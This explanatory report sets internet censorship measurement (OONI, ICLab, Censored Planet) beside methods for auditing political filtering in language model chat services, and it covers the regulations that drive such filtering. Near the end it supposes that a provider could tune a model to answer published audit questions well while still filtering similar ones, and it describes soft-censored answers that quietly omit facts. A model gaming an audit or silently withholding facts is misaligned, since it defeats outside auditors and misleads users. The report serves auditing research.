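# Lessons from internet censorship measurement for auditing political filtering in language models

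## Network blocking, political filtering in language models, and how each is measured

Network censorship blocks or tampers with internet traffic so that users cannot reach certain content. China's national filter, the Great Firewall, has operated since the late 1990s, and researchers have measured such systems since the 2000s by requesting websites and recording the responses. Political filtering in language models is a newer practice. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, and companies offer such models to the public as chat services. In political filtering, the company behind a model withholds or alters political content in its answers because a state demands it, because of political pressure, or to avoid such demands or pressure.

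An audit tests a system from outside by systematically controlling its inputs and recording its outputs. Censorship researchers have worked this way for two decades because censors rarely publish their rules. Whether these methods suit language models depends first on where interference can happen in a network and in a model.

### From a device to a website

When someone on a censored network types in the address of a foreign newspaper, their device looks up the site's numerical address by sending a query to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. These queries often travel unencrypted. In a technique called DNS poisoning, a censor on the path can send back a false answer before the true one arrives, so the browser goes to the wrong address or fails to connect. According to the history of Chinese censorship in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese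 LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, Lowe and colleagues uncovered DNS poisoning in the Great Firewall in 2007.

Once the device has the address, it opens a connection. The censor can drop every packet bound for that address or return a false "destination unreachable" error. This method is crude because one address may serve many unrelated sites, which are then blocked too. In *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*, Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues (2025) list this overblocking among the drawbacks a censor has to weigh, along with spending on equipment and staff, and lost reputation.

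If the site uses plain HTTP, equipment on the path can read the whole request. Studies of the Great Firewall in 2006 and 2007 found that a sensitive keyword in the request triggered forged "reset" packets, which end a connection as if the other side had closed it. Most sites have since moved to HTTPS, which encrypts the page. But the opening message of an HTTPS connection still commonly includes the site's name, unencrypted, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI), because one server may host many sites and uses the name to select the right one. A censor can read that name and cut the connection before any content is sent.

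The censor can also substitute its own page announcing the ban. This block page is easy for a researcher to identify as censorship. Wendzel and colleagues call such censorship overt and contrast it with covert systems, which produce misleading errors so that users do not notice the censorship. A timeout or reset may come from a covert censor, but it may also come from an overloaded server, a bad connection, or a website that itself chooses to block visitors from certain countries.

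Researchers detect blocking by requesting each website on a fixed test list from a vantage point, meaning a particular device on a particular network. They compare the result with a control measurement, the same request made from a place where they expect no censorship. If both requests fail, the site is probably down. If only the first fails, blocking is likely, though the result could be a false positive, a failure with some other cause that is counted as censorship. Providers within one country may block differently, so projects usually report coverage by autonomous system, a network under one operator. Instead of using local devices, some projects use remote measurement, which infers blocking from how machines in the country respond to probes from abroad.

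Much Chinese censorship happens inside products rather than on the network. Knockel and colleagues found in 2011 that TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China, filtered keywords mostly in the program on the user's machine. Ruan and colleagues showed in 2016 that combinations of keywords, as well as single keywords, could trigger censorship on the messaging service WeChat. These product filters resemble filtering in a language model chat service more closely than the Great Firewall does.

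### From a question to an answer

Political bias can enter a chat service through the model's training data. A model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. The provider chooses that text and can remove pages from it. The text may also be skewed without any decision by the provider. If a government has already removed one account of an event from the public web, the model will mostly learn the other. As Ablove and colleagues argue, the scale of the data makes it practically impossible to exclude everything objectionable, and a model can generate a forbidden statement that was not in its training data.

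Later training shapes how the model responds. The provider trains it on examples of following instructions, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the responses the provider prefers. This stage can teach the model to refuse, or to give a preferred version of events fluently and with no sign that anything is missing. An answer that leaves out or plays down politically important facts is soft censorship, and counting refusals won't detect it.

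Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some companies publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model without the company's service. A model run this way keeps the effects of training but not the remaining layers of filtering.

The next layer is the system prompt, hidden instructions that a service commonly places ahead of the user's question. These can tell the model how to treat a disputed subject, and the provider can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. An input filter may also check the question against a list of keywords or with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. If the question fails, the model never receives it, and the user sees a message from the filter instead.

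Many services also search the web and pass the results to the model. A filter can remove some of these results, and the search engine may already have left others out to meet its own legal duties. Finally, an output filter can check the answer as it appears. Ablove and colleagues saw services show part or all of a response and then replace it with an error message. Across five Chinese services, they found blocking at the input, search and output stages.

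The route an auditor takes therefore determines which layers the audit can detect. A test on downloadable weights covers only training, while a test in the chat window covers every layer, but the auditor cannot easily tell them apart. The API, the interface through which programs send questions to a model, falls between the two. It may lack the chat product's system prompt, its search and some of its filters, so the same model can respond differently through the API and the chat window on the same day.

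### Other causes of a refusal

A refusal is a response in which a model or service declines to do what the user asked, either in words or with an error message. Refusals are easy to count, but a high count on political questions is, on its own, weak evidence of political filtering, for much the same reason that a timeout is weak evidence of network blocking.

Safety rules are the most common alternative explanation for apparent political filtering. Providers train models to decline requests for bomb-making instructions, and this training can also lead a model to decline questions about a terrorist attack or a violent crackdown, without any political motive. A model may also decline because it lacks information, for example about a provincial official whom its training data barely mention or an election held after the data end. A length limit can cut an answer off mid-sentence, which looks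 like an output filter from outside.

A careless audit would record some ordinary faults and quota limits as censorship. The scraper that Ablove and colleagues built to imitate a user had to recognise rate-limit messages and requeue the affected questions. Kimi, one of the services, limited free questions so strictly that the researchers opened a new browser session for each question. Error messages also varied in clarity.

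A model can also refuse a question by chance and answer it the next time. Auditors can account for chance and temporary faults by repeating each question. Safety rules and ignorance give the same result at every attempt, so to tell them apart from political filtering, auditors need matched questions that differ only in their politics.

### Governments that press for filtering

China regulates the content of answers directly, mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, says the Measures have been in force since 15 August 2023 and that China has no single comprehensive AI law. Article 4, in the English text of Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services to adhere to "core socialist values"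 and bars incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company may lawfully run a different product abroad. Separate rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, which also include content requirements, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turns these principles into technical requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight of them, grouped under socialist core values, include subversion, separatism and harm to the "national image", but also terrorism and pornography. The other 23 cover areas such as discrimination, trade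 secrets, privacy and unreliable medical content. A refusal that complies with Chinese rules can therefore be unrelated to politics.

The requirements reach most of the layers described above:

- Providers may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and they must filter all training data.
- At least 90 percent of sampled output, taken straight from the model before any further processing, must be free of all 31 risks.
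- Services must check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means. They must also announce a rule under which repeated illegal input leads to measures such as suspension.
- The recommended keyword library holds at least 10,000 entries, with updates at least once a week.

The 90 percent figure helps explain why providers add filters. Up to one in ten raw outputs may fail, which would mean a large number of forbidden answers in a service with millions of users.

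The standard also limits refusals. Models must decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. For testing, it recommends a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse, with the second bank covering China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider that wants to satisfy both demands has good reason to answer a question about the political system but leave out the sensitive parts. If so, one should expect soft censorship from a compliant service, and a low refusal rate is a poor measure of how free its answers are.

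It is less certain how strictly officials apply these measures. The editors of the English translation say it is unclear whether the more stringent ones can be enforced, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. But Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all helped to draft the document, so they were already familiar with its contents.

The United States federal government uses its purchasing to influence political content in language models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. Under the second, models must stay politically neutral and must not slant their answers to serve "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the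 user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. New contracts must contain terms on both principles, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The requirements do not apply to national security systems or to models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences. They lapse in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Agencies have begun to act on them. The Department of Energy, for example, sent the policy to its contracting officers on 8 May in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026).

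Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the policy does not ban any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Some of the information would be valuable to an outside auditor. Agencies may ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, the results of tests with paired political questions, and any change a vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the answers.

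It also sets no rules for the chat services that the public uses. A vendor might still find it simpler to maintain one model for all customers, and the terms of a federal contract would then shape everyone's answers. Auditors could look for signs of this by comparing answers from before and after the March 2026 deadline.

A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, would apply to consumer products. Citing Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, the FTC (2026) argues that a company may be misleading its customers if it bends a model's answers toward "undisclosed ideological objectives". The proposal also targets state law. The commission says Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported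 in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, under the FTC's interpretation, a company that trains a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might break the law.

The FTC announced its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote and took comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register entry listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's note, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and interprets this one as more a demand for disclosure than a ban.

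The three policies differ in force. China's rules name political content that a service must not produce, and officials reportedly ordered two services to stop operating in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. Under the US purchasing policy, companies risk losing contracts, and the FTC's text is still a proposal. All three could still lead a company to change its model's political answers, but they differ on what counts as political. The Chinese standard treats discriminatory content as a safety risk, while the FTC suspects that training a model to avoid such content may serve an ideology. No neutral authority defines the boundary between "safety" and "political" refusals, so an auditor who sorts refusals into these categories has to define it in advance and publish the definition.

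### Place, account and text

A network censor usually filters traffic by location. Xu and colleagues found in 2011 that the Great Firewall's keyword filtering happened mostly at the national border. Two customers of the same internet provider will often encounter the same block, whoever they are, and a traveller will no longer encounter it after crossing into another country. When a site uses HTTPS, the censor can see little beyond its IP address and name. Because blocking depends on location, censorship researchers have put much effort into getting vantage points in many networks.

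A model provider sees far more: the full text of the question, its language, often the earlier conversation, and an account. Many Chinese services require a phone number to register, and some accept only mainland numbers, which are tied to identity cards. The provider can vary its answers by any of these, so the vantage point for a model has to be defined by account, product and language as well as location. The provider can also notice an auditor, because someone who works through a list of forbidden questions from one account looks like the kind of user that services are supposed to suspend under the Chinese standard. Answers collected after a restriction begins may not match what other people get.

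The provider can also change the product for everyone overnight. It can update a system prompt or keyword list on its own servers without installing equipment in any network, and users cannot keep the old version unless the company has published the weights. Keyword lists at Chinese services are due for renewal every week, so an audit describes a service only on the days the audit ran.

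## Measurements run on volunteers' devices

Researchers can measure censorship on many networks by asking people who use those networks to run tests. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) has done this since 2012. Its free app, OONI Probe, tests websites and messaging services from the user's own phone or computer and by default publishes the results almost immediately. OONI's *Year in Review* for 2025 reports billions of measurements from tens of thousands of networks in 245 countries and territories, with the app on hundreds of thousands of devices.

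Volunteers are useful mainly because they have ordinary home and mobile connections. *Exploring the Design Space of Longitudinal Censorship Measurement Platforms* (Razaghpanah, Li and colleagues, 2016) compared OONI with ICLab, a platform that mostly used virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere. Over 100 days, ICLab covered 151 countries and OONI only 46, but OONI averaged 3.15 networks per country against ICLab's 1.46. In Saudi Arabia and India, OONI also recorded many DNS anomalies and failed connections that ICLab did not encounter, which the researchers attributed to OONI's residential vantage points. OONI has since caught up in the number of countries it covers, and it still has the advantage of home connections.

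### One website, two tests

OONI's website test is called Web Connectivity. As OONI explains, the app goes through roughly the same steps as a browser:

1. It identifies the DNS resolver, the server that answers the device's DNS queries.
2. It asks that resolver for the website's numerical address.
3. It tries to open a connection to each address it receives.
4. If the site uses HTTPS, it starts an encrypted session.
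5. It requests the page.

A control server on an uncensored network repeats every step except the first, and software compares the two sets of results. It records a DNS anomaly if the numerical addresses differ, and another anomaly if the connection or the page request fails only on the volunteer's network. When both sides receive a page, according to OONI's *Web Connectivity*, the pages count as different if their status codes do not match, or if their length, header names and titles all differ, so a new advertisement alone would not be enough.

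The app records which DNS resolver a device uses because it may not belong to the local internet provider. One volunteer's test in Australia showed the BBC as blocked because the device was using a Russian resolver that blocked the site, even though Australia did not.

The control can also cause errors. OONI's early tests fetched the comparison copy through Tor, an anonymity network. Many websites block Tor users or show them a different page, which led to many false positives. OONI therefore moved to a control server that websites were less likely to treat differently.

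### Anomalies and confirmed blocks

If the two sets of results match, OONI records the website as accessible. If they differ, it labels the result "confirmed blocked" only if the software also finds a fingerprint, meaning a known block page or an IP address already linked to censorship. Otherwise, it records an anomaly. Staff review the fingerprints by hand before adding them to the database.

Two tests from early 2023 show the difference between a confirmed block and an anomaly. On an Iranian network, a query for Instagram returned 10.10.34.35, a private address that hosts Iran's block page. OONI had this address on file, so its software marked the block as confirmed. On a network in Pakistan, the app found the correct address for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and connected to it, but something reset the connection right after the opening HTTPS message, as happens when a network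 filters by site name. OONI couldn't tell from the reset who had sent it, so the result remained an anomaly.

The labels "confirmed" and "anomaly" therefore describe the kind of evidence, and most real blocking appears in OONI's data as anomalies. A country whose providers display block pages will have many confirmed cases, while one whose providers silently cut connections may have very few. Ranking countries by confirmed blocks would partly measure how openly they censor.

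Anomalies also have many causes other than censorship. Large websites often direct visitors to a nearby server, so the volunteer and the control receive different addresses. Some sites show different pages in different countries. OONI advises researchers to look for the same error recurring for the same site on the same network over a long period. A single failed connection among many successful ones is probably a false positive.

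A fourth label, "failed", marks tests that did not work properly. OONI found that the two most common causes are an unreachable control server and an unknown error in the app. OONI's public website hides failed tests by default, although censorship can cause some of these failures.

OONI plans to replace the broad "anomaly" label with more precise ones. OONI's *Ontology*, part of the technical documentation for its data analysis, sets out six states:

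| Present label | Planned state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Blocked | A distinctive sign, such as a known block page |
| Anomaly | Consistent with blocking | The failure points to blocking, but without such a sign |
| Anomaly | Not working, cause unclear | Blocking and an ordinary fault are both plausible |
| Anomaly | Not working, no sign of blocking | The site appears to be down |
| OK | Reachable | The site works |
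| None | Not enough data | Too few measurements to judge |

The last state exists because readers tend to remember a label and forget its caveat. OONI would rather change the label than publish "blocked" with low confidence. The analysis software calculates scores between 0 and 1, but its developers set the weights by hand and have never checked them against cases with a known answer. OONI's *User guide* recommends reporting counts instead, such as "37 of 42 measurements", which others can check.

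### Choosing which websites to test

OONI can find blocking only on the sites it tests. Volunteers everywhere test a global list of internationally relevant websites, mostly in English, and a second list for the country they are in. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has hosted these lists publicly since 2014, and OONI helps manage and update them. ICLab and Censored Planet, a project that measures blocking remotely, have used the same lists. Agreement between the projects is weaker evidence than it seems because they share the lists' omissions.

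A list usually has no more than 1,000 addresses, since volunteers may have slow connections. Contributors sort them into 30 categories, from news media and political criticism to pornography and hate speech, so that the lists cover more than the subjects a researcher already suspects. OONI's *Test Lists* asks contributors to learn which minorities, activists and disputes matter in the country and find the websites that represent them, rather than copy a ranking of popular sites or a government's blocklist. This takes local knowledge more than technical skill. In 2025, OONI's partners held workshops on the lists for India and Nepal.

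Most sites are accessible when contributors add them to the test lists. This is deliberate, because it lets OONI detect when a block starts. Sites that a government has officially unblocked are also worth keeping on the lists, because OONI found Vimeo and Reddit still blocked in Indonesia more than two years after the authorities had lifted the bans.

The lists miss whatever their contributors do not think of, and websites disappear or change address. Tang, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists*, tried to automate some of the work of compiling lists. They combined the Citizen Lab lists with older ones, including leaked government blocklists, to get 139,957 addresses. Only 51,313 still led to a working page with enough text to analyse. They used software to extract topics and keywords from these pages, and ChatGPT and Google Trends to find related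 ones. Searching Google for these terms produced 119,255 addresses to test.

The researchers requested each address repeatedly over several months from servers in eleven cities. They then used OONI Probe to check the addresses that behaved differently from a baseline in the United States, Britain and France. They found 1,490 domains that failed consistently, triggered OONI anomalies and were missing from the original lists. Direct tests against the Great Firewall confirmed that it blocks 527 of them.

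The other domains are less certain. The same procedure flagged 134 domains in Tokyo and 194 in Taipei, where little or no censorship was likely, so even a failure that lasts for months can have another cause. The method is also biased towards English-language pages and subjects censored in China, because the original lists are. The test servers were mostly in data centres, and the one in Singapore could open sites that the country's consumer internet providers block. Tang and colleagues conclude that subject experts are still necessary, and their results support that. Automation is good at finding more sites on known themes, but a person has to notice a new political dispute in a small country.

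### When volunteers stop testing

OONI does not control when or where people run its app. Suppose one provider in a country blocks a news site and another does not. In March, one volunteer runs 80 tests on the first network and others run 20 on the second, so 80 percent of the tests fail. In April, the volunteer on the first network uninstalls the app, and the failure rate drops to zero. An analyst looking only at the country's overall rate might conclude that the block has ended, although neither provider has changed anything. Analysts can avoid this mistake by tracking each network separately and reporting how many tests came from each.

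OONI also tends to receive more measurements when a new block begins, probably because people are more motivated to test. A rise in the number of anomalies may therefore reflect both more blocking and more testing.

A complete shutdown reduces the data collected from volunteers' devices. On 8 January 2026, during widespread protests, Iran cut almost all of its international internet traffic in little more than two hours. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) shows that the number of OONI measurements fell at the same time, leaving researchers with the least data when interference was most severe. They could still follow the shutdown because other projects measured traffic volumes and probed Iranian networks from abroad.

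OONI's automatic detector looks for sudden changes in results, so an hour with no measurements does not trigger it, even if the cause is a total shutdown. A chart that shows the blocking rate as zero when there are no tests would also make the country appear fully open. OONI therefore leaves gaps in its planned charts and shows the number of measurements underneath. The detector also monitors only a short list of sites, mainly for social media and messaging, so it would miss a new block on a national newspaper even if volunteers had recorded it.

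A loss of funding can also interrupt measurement. US government grants and contracts once supplied a significant part of OONI's budget, and cuts in 2025 put its future work in doubt. A donation campaign at the end of that year raised €45,108.

### Faulty and suspicious results

Anyone can submit measurements to OONI, so some of the data may be wrong or fake. OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials*, published in July 2026, reports how often the organisation found signs of this.

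One check compared the country and network each app reported with those of the IP address it used to contact OONI's server. In logs from 19 to 21 March 2025, 1,196 of 16,139 samples, or 7.41 percent, did not match. Most of the mismatches seemed to come from VPNs. For example, 49 samples were labelled as Canadian but arrived from Russian addresses, all belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a VPN service. OONI found no significant number of mismatches that it could attribute to tampering. But the samples cover only three days, and attackers who submitted false results from the network they reported would pass this check.

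Another check for wrong times compared when each measurement started with when it was submitted. Among about 34 million measurements from March 2025, the two times differed by more than an hour in 0.82 percent. Some devices had stored their results and uploaded them later, and others had inaccurate clocks. Many of the larger differences came from one network in Venezuela, where OONI's partners had accidentally set the wrong time zone.

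The strangest results came from a program called "ooniprobe-react-os", which OONI did not recognise. It submitted about 200 website tests a minute, all labelled as coming from China. Only one percent of the sources OONI examined exceeded 54 a minute. The program's tests also finished faster than other tests from China, although such a volume should have slowed them down. OONI has not established who runs it or why. Counting every measurement from China equally would give this program a great deal of influence over the results.

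OONI's own app sometimes produces false signs of blocking. The messaging service Signal replaced the root certificate that its software uses to verify connections, and older versions of OONI Probe then rejected Signal's valid certificates. The results looked like strong evidence of blocking, and the control could not reveal the mistake because its server did not have the outdated certificate. OONI suggests checking which app versions and networks show the error. The app is at fault if the error appears on many unrelated networks but only in old versions, while the network is the likely cause if the error appears in every version but on only one network.

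Deliberate fakes are harder to deal with. If an analyst checks only whether any test in a country showed blocking, one fake result is enough to produce a false positive. Forty-two measurements may also all come from one device. OONI now wants several established devices to support any major finding, and is introducing anonymous credentials to verify a device's track record without identifying its owner. It marks doubtful results rather than altering submitted data, so that other researchers can decide for themselves.

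### What a model audit can borrow

Publishing raw data would carry over to model audits with little change. OONI recalculates its verdicts centrally from stored measurements, so it can correct old results when its methods improve. Auditors could do the same if they saved every question and full answer, along with the date, product, language and type of account. Saving this data matters even more in model audits, because nobody can collect a chat service's old answers after the provider changes it.

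Graded verdicts would also be useful. The closest equivalent of a block page is a fixed error message from an input or output filter. Once auditors have verified such a message, software can recognise later copies, which would confirm that a filter acted but not that its purpose was political. A refusal generated by the model, or an answer that omits an important fact, should count as an anomaly until repeated tests and comparisons rule out other explanations. Questions with too few usable answers need a separate label, or a service that was offline during the audit could appear uncensored.

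Auditors could also maintain public lists of questions, as the Citizen Lab does with websites, with help from local experts and including subjects that nobody censors yet. But publishing a list is riskier for model audits than for website tests. If a censor unblocks a website to defeat a test, users can read the site, whereas a model provider could train its model to answer the published questions well and continue to filter similar ones.

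Paired controls need the most adaptation. The control server can fetch a website's original page, but a model's answer has no uncensored original. The control therefore has to be a different question, model or product, which may differ from the test in ways unrelated to censorship. Comparing page content is already one of the parts of OONI's test most prone to false positives, and a model may also word its answer differently every time.

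Recruiting volunteers would also bring smaller benefits to an audit of language models than it brings to OONI. A new OONI volunteer may add a network that nobody has tested, but a hundred people who use the same chat service in the same language and country may all be testing the same filter. Auditors would probably learn more from a few accounts that differ in language, country and product. The volunteers could also lose their accounts, and they might not get the answers that other users get, since a provider may recognise an audit from the questions. Network censors may do something similar. Wendzel and colleagues describe a study of Turkmenistan in which researchers noticed that the censor might recognise a testing machine and stop blocking it.

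## Measurements from remote servers and rented machines

Researchers can also measure blocking without asking anyone in the country to run an app, either by renting a connection there or by testing from abroad. Both approaches let researchers decide what to test and when. But the test traffic takes a different route from a household's traffic, so it may not be censored the same way.

### ICLab's rented connections

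ICLab, the VPN-based platform in the 2016 comparison with OONI, began continuous measurements late that year. *ICLab* (Akhavan Niaki, Cho and colleagues, 2019) describes 281 vantage points in 62 countries. Of these, 264 were commercial VPN servers and 17 were small devices run by volunteers. A central server sent out the test lists, and each vantage point tried every site on its list at least once every three days.

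For each attempt, ICLab saved the DNS answers from a local resolver and a public one, the site's security certificates, the full page, the route to the site's server and a copy of every packet. The packet copies were especially useful for detecting forged packets. Some censorship equipment receives only a copy of the traffic and can't remove anything from the connection, so it sends a forged packet timed to arrive before the real one. The user's computer accepts the first packet and discards the second, but ICLab's recording contained both, with the same sequence number and different contents.

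Ordinary faults can produce the same conflict, so ICLab also required a sign of intent, either a known block page or a packet that ends the connection. Between January 2017 and September 2018, it recorded about 19.5 million apparent injections, of which only 143,225 (0.7 percent) met this standard. The researchers labeled another 15.6 million failures "probable censorship" but left them out of their main results because a local outage or a website's own security rules could also explain them.

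Censors tend to redirect many blocked sites to the same few addresses, and ICLab used this pattern to tell false DNS answers from ordinary differences between countries. It counted a group of websites as censored if they all led to one address from the vantage point but to addresses in more than 11 networks from the control locations. The researchers checked these results against block pages and failed page loads and estimated a false positive rate of about one in 10,000.

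ICLab's researchers still had to review results by hand. In South Korea, someone on the network path was inserting a tracking script into 5 to 30 percent of the pages that ICLab loaded. The script set off the detectors for both injected packets and block pages, although it had nothing to do with censorship.

### How a VPN differs from a home connection

VPN companies do not always put their servers where they advertise them. ICLab therefore measured how long messages took to travel between each VPN server and machines in known places. If a message would have had to travel faster than 153 kilometres per millisecond, about half the speed of light, ICLab rejected the advertised location. The companies advertised servers in 216 countries, and ICLab could confirm servers in only 55 of them. This may explain why ICLab reported far fewer countries in 2019 than the 151 in the earlier comparison.

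A VPN server in the right country is usually in a commercial data centre, whose internet provider may filter less than one that serves homes. Akhavan Niaki and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the filtering residents experience. In countries where they had both VPNs and volunteers' devices, they found identical block pages on both, which suggests similar filtering policies. But two networks can use the same block page and block different numbers of sites.

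Later evidence supports the lower-bound interpretation. In *Pathfinder*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of rented connection and confirmed that home networks were censored more aggressively than data centres. They chose a service that routes traffic through home connections, an option ICLab's researchers had rejected on ethical grounds.

Websites may also turn VPN users away. From one VPN server in the United States, Netflix's domain name resolved to an unusable address, possibly because Netflix was refusing VPN customers. Researchers can lose access to the servers without warning. ICLab lost its Iranian vantage points in May 2017 after a change in international sanctions, and one VPN company's unannounced configuration changes caused a year-long outage in several countries.

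A volunteer's device can also be unrepresentative. ICLab's figures for Kenya jumped from about 0.4 percent of sites blocked to 10 percent in March 2017, then fell back. The jump occurred because the device there was on a network with a commercial filter against pornography, gambling and proxy sites that month, not because the country's policy had changed.

### Hyperquack

Censored Planet, a University of Michigan project that began measuring in August 2018, infers blocking from abroad and does not need to control any machine in the country it studies. The platform described in *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020) combined four techniques for doing this. One of them, Hyperquack, uses ordinary public web servers to detect filtering by site name.

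Suppose researchers in the United States want to know whether a country blocks a particular news site. Hyperquack works as follows:

1. It selects a public web server in that country, which has no connection with the news site.
2. It asks the server for several made-up sites, such as example1.com. The server hosts none of them and gives its usual reply, perhaps an error or a redirect. Hyperquack saves this reply as a template.
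3. It sends the server another request, this time with the news site's name. In an HTTP request the name goes in the "Host" field, and in HTTPS it goes in the SNI field.
4. It compares the new reply with the template.

The server does not host the news site either, so it should reply as it did to the made-up names. If the result is a reset, a timeout or a block page instead, equipment along the path has probably reacted to the name. The news site never receives a request, so the result does not depend on whether it is online or blocks foreign visitors.

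Hyperquack can also detect interference other than blocking. On 17 July 2019, Kazakhstan's government began intercepting encrypted web traffic, and internet providers told customers to install a government certificate that would keep their browsers from warning them about the interception. *Censored Planet Observatory* (Sundara Raman, 2020) reports that Hyperquack received this certificate when it connected to some Kazakh servers. Follow-up tests found it on 7 to 24 percent of the servers tested and for 37 domains, mostly belonging to Google, Facebook and the social network VK. Chrome, Firefox and Safari later blocked the certificate.

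### Satellite, Quack and Augur

Satellite measures DNS manipulation by sending queries to resolvers that accept them from anyone and comparing the answers with those of trusted resolvers elsewhere. Because different addresses may be legitimate, it also checks whether they belong to the same network or serve the same page.

Quack uses echo servers, which return whatever they receive. It sends an echo server a message that looks like a web request for a sensitive site. If the message fails to come back, but harmless messages sent before and after do, a censor has probably reacted to the site's name. Quack can repeat the test with "discard" servers, which accept messages and return nothing. The sensitive name then crosses the network only on the way to the server, so comparing the two tests can show which direction the censor filters.

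Augur tests whether a website and a distant router can exchange packets. It relies on routers that number their outgoing packets with a single counter. Augur sends the website a connection request with the router's address forged as the sender, and the website replies to the router. The router did not expect this reply, so it sends a rejection, which advances its counter. Augur checks the counter before and after this exchange. If the counter advances less than expected, the website's reply probably never arrived. If it advances more than expected, this suggests that the router's rejection did not reach the website, which then kept repeating its reply.

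### Blocking that outside tests miss

Hyperquack works only if a censor also filters requests that enter from abroad. China filters in both directions, which makes it relatively easy to study from outside. In Russia, providers often filter close to their own customers, and the equipment may not filter requests from abroad. *ProtoScan* (2025) compared tests of inbound traffic with Quack's results on the same parts of the network. In many countries, Quack found significant blocking where the inbound tests found little or none, because Quack's echoed messages also travel outwards. If Hyperquack finds no blocking, that is therefore only weak evidence that residents can open a site.

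Even two tests of the same server can give different results. Routers spread traffic over several equally good paths and may choose between them based on details such as the sender's port number, which usually changes with every connection. In *Understanding Routing-Induced Censorship Changes Globally*, Bhaskar and Pearce (2024) controlled these details and repeated each test at 30-minute intervals. The measured censorship depended on the path in 17 of the 21 countries they studied. Between the same two endpoints, tests using some combinations of sender address and port detected up to twice as much censorship as tests using others.

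Tests from inside a country have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues sent requests from the same vantage points to control servers in different parts of the world and found that blocking varied with the destination in 110 of 120 countries. Requests from India to servers in the Middle East were blocked 8 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 percent on other paths. Inconsistent results may come from the network itself, so researchers should record the path before concluding that a policy has changed.

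### Which machines Censored Planet uses

The people who operate the remote machines have not volunteered, so Censored Planet restricts which machines it uses to reduce the risk to individuals. It prefers machines that belong to internet infrastructure or large organisations, since the authorities are unlikely to mistake them for someone's personal computer. Augur uses routers at least two steps away from end users. For Satellite, the project found more than 8.2 million open resolvers but used only about 30,000 whose names marked them as name servers. For Hyperquack, it selected web servers with extended validation certificates, which companies usually hold.

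The project also limits how often it contacts each machine. Its own measuring computers host a public web page that explains the research and offers an opt-out, and their registration records identify the project. During the first 20 months, the researchers received about one complaint a month, some of them automated. None reported technical or legal harm.

Even with these restrictions, Censored Planet tested 2,000 domains a week in 2020 from more than 95,000 vantage points in 221 countries and territories. About 1,400 of the domains came from the Citizen Lab's global list, and the rest were popular sites. By the end of March 2020, the project had collected 21.8 billion data points in 20 months.

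Sundara Raman and colleagues compared one month of data from each of three platforms. "Continuity" here means the share of networks measured in one week that are measured again the next week.

| Platform | Month | Countries and territories | Networks | Median networks per country | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored Planet | March 2020 | 221 | 9,014 | 8 | 96% |
| OONI | March 2020 | 156 | 1,915 | 4 | 36% |
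| ICLab | September 2018 | 48 | 56 | 1 | 64% |

ICLab's figures come from a different month, the latest available at the time, and its VPN outages may have lowered them. The comparison with OONI is fairer and shows the main benefit of remote measurement, which is that Censored Planet could return to almost all of the same networks each week. But the table does not measure how closely each platform's results match what people at home experience.

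The project has since changed, and the version timeline in Censored Planet's documentation lists only Satellite and Hyperquack, with the latest version of each dating from mid-2021. Measurements appear to continue, since Voidly (2026), an independent censorship tracker, attributes records from 11 June 2026 to Censored Planet. In one of these records, 123 of 172 probes for nytimes.com timed out.

### From billions of results to 15 events

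Censored Planet's first pass marked about 1.5 billion of its 21.8 billion results as blocked. The researchers then grouped similar web pages from these results and labelled each group by hand as block pages or false positives. Many false positives came from websites' own checks for automated visitors. This step removed about 500 million results, a third of those marked as blocked.

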